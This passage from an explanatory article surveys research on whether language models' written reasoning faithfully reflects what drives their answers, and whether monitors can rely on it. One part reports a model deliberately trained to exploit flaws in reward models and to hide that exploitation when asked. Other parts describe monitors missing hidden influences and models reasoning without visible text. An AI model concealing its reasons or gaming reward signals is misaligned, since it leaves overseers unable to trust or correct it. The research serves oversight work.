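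Gema and colleagues also had two other language models look for tailored answers, with and without access to the reasoning. The reasoning helped the weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, in both settings. It detectably helped the stronger one, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the information was in the user's message. This is a serious limitation for supervising agents by reading what they write, because agents spend much of their time reading tool results.

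### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Many units work at once to produce an answer, and a few paragraphs can't list every influence on it. A doctor's explanation can be incomplete in the same way if she attributes a diagnosis to a rash but leaves out the colleague's remark that made her look for one.

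They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then measured whether the text itself affected the answer, by combining questions and reasoning from different runs:

direct effect = P(hint, old reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)
indirect effect = P(no hint, new reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

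Suppose a model has a 10% probability of giving the hinted answer when the prompt contains no hint and includes the reasoning the model wrote before it saw the hint. If adding the hint while keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If the researcher instead leaves out the hint and pastes in the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it, and the probability rises to 60%, the indirect effect is 50 points. Most of the hint's influence then passes through the text.

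With the professor's hint, all three models showed a clear indirect effect on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. With a data tag that revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

These results show that a model's written reasoning can cause its answer, but such reasoning can still mislead a reader. If the professor's opinion causes the model to write an argument for B, and the argument causes it to answer B, the reader sees only the argument. Unless she knows about the professor, she can't object that he was wrong. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave out hints like this because a hint can nudge the reasoning without being mentioned, and mentioning it would rarely help the model reach an answer.

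Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question 128 times to see whether models omit hints because a single explanation has limited room. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts would reach that figure, and a user normally sees only one attempt. More attempts made little difference for the data tag, so limited room can't be the only reason models omit hints.

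### When a model has to write things down

Written reasoning is most trustworthy on problems that a model can't solve without it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before producing the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read the result back and continue from there. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore recommends treating the text as a scratchpad for memory and planning instead of a story about the model's reasoning. METR concludes from its experiments that the scratchpad might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice.

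Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning partway through. Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 + 96 and has written that 17 × 24 is 408. A researcher changes this to 418 and lets the model continue. If it answers 514, it relied on the written number. If it answers 504, it either corrected the error or didn't need the text.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes, which suggests that on some tasks their answers depended little on the written reasoning.

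Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to hints in 2025. Some hints gave the answer away, while others took several steps to work out. Models often used the simple hints without saying so. With the complex hints, unacknowledged use fell almost to the rate expected by chance, because the models had to work through the steps in their written reasoning.

This is a practical reason to read what models write, since a complicated plan to do harm would probably require a lot of reasoning. However, newer models can solve more problems without visible reasoning, as OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) report.

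### Training models to describe themselves

Developers can train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a method that encourages the text to contain as much information as possible about the model's output. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. On three benchmarks, the training made safety-related behaviour easier to predict, both from the text and from the activations. But text that predicts an output doesn't necessarily explain what caused it. Reasoning that only stated "the answer will be B" would predict the output perfectly without explaining why the model gave that answer.

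Another approach is to train a model on descriptions of itself that researchers have already checked. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues used interpretability methods to measure, for instance, what a feature represents and how particular words in the prompt affect the output, then trained models to state the results in plain language. The models could answer some new questions of this kind. They also generally explained themselves better than a different model explained them, which suggests that they draw on their own internal states. But their descriptions can be only as good as the methods that supplied the training answers, and those methods make mistakes.

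Researchers can also check a model's self-report by changing its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

Such checks matter most if training has taught a model to leave something out. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to do this. Those researchers first trained it on documents about flaws in the scoring systems that developers use to train language models, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and penalised it for mentioning them, so it did not disclose them when asked.

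The researchers still found the flaws in the model's activations, though they knew what to look for, as they had with the cosine problem. A feature that represented the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability that the model would begin an extra verse about its poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

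*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a more general check. A model solves some problems itself, and for others it is given the correct answer and told to write a convincing argument for it. A simple classifier is then used to distinguish the two kinds of reasoning from the model's activations as the model rereads the question and the reasoning. The classifier could succeed just by detecting differences in style produced by the two instructions, so the paper includes a second set of cases, in which a hint changed the model's answer but the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

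### Human explanations and the double standard

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. All four were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Position affected their choices much as a planted hint can affect a model's answer.

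In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers is a double standard. A judge explains a sentence by citing facts and legal principles, and no one expects her to describe her brain activity as well. On their view, an algorithm that gives the same kind of reasons shouldn't have to reveal its inner workings either.

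One reply is that a person's explanation can deserve more trust than a similar one from a model. A person who says she carried the 1 probably did, because she learned the explanation along with the method, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku learned the two separately. People also have long experience of when other people's reasons are unreliable, and courts have cross-examination and appeals to deal with unreliable reasons. A single model may repeat the same unacknowledged mistake in millions of decisions.

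The double-standard argument shows that imperfect self-reports are not enough reason to prefer a human decision-maker. It is less convincing as a reason to accept a model's account without checking it, because models are much easier to check than people. A researcher can run a model with and without a certain fact in its input in seconds, but nobody can have a judge sentence the same defendant with and without that fact in the file and no memory of the first time.
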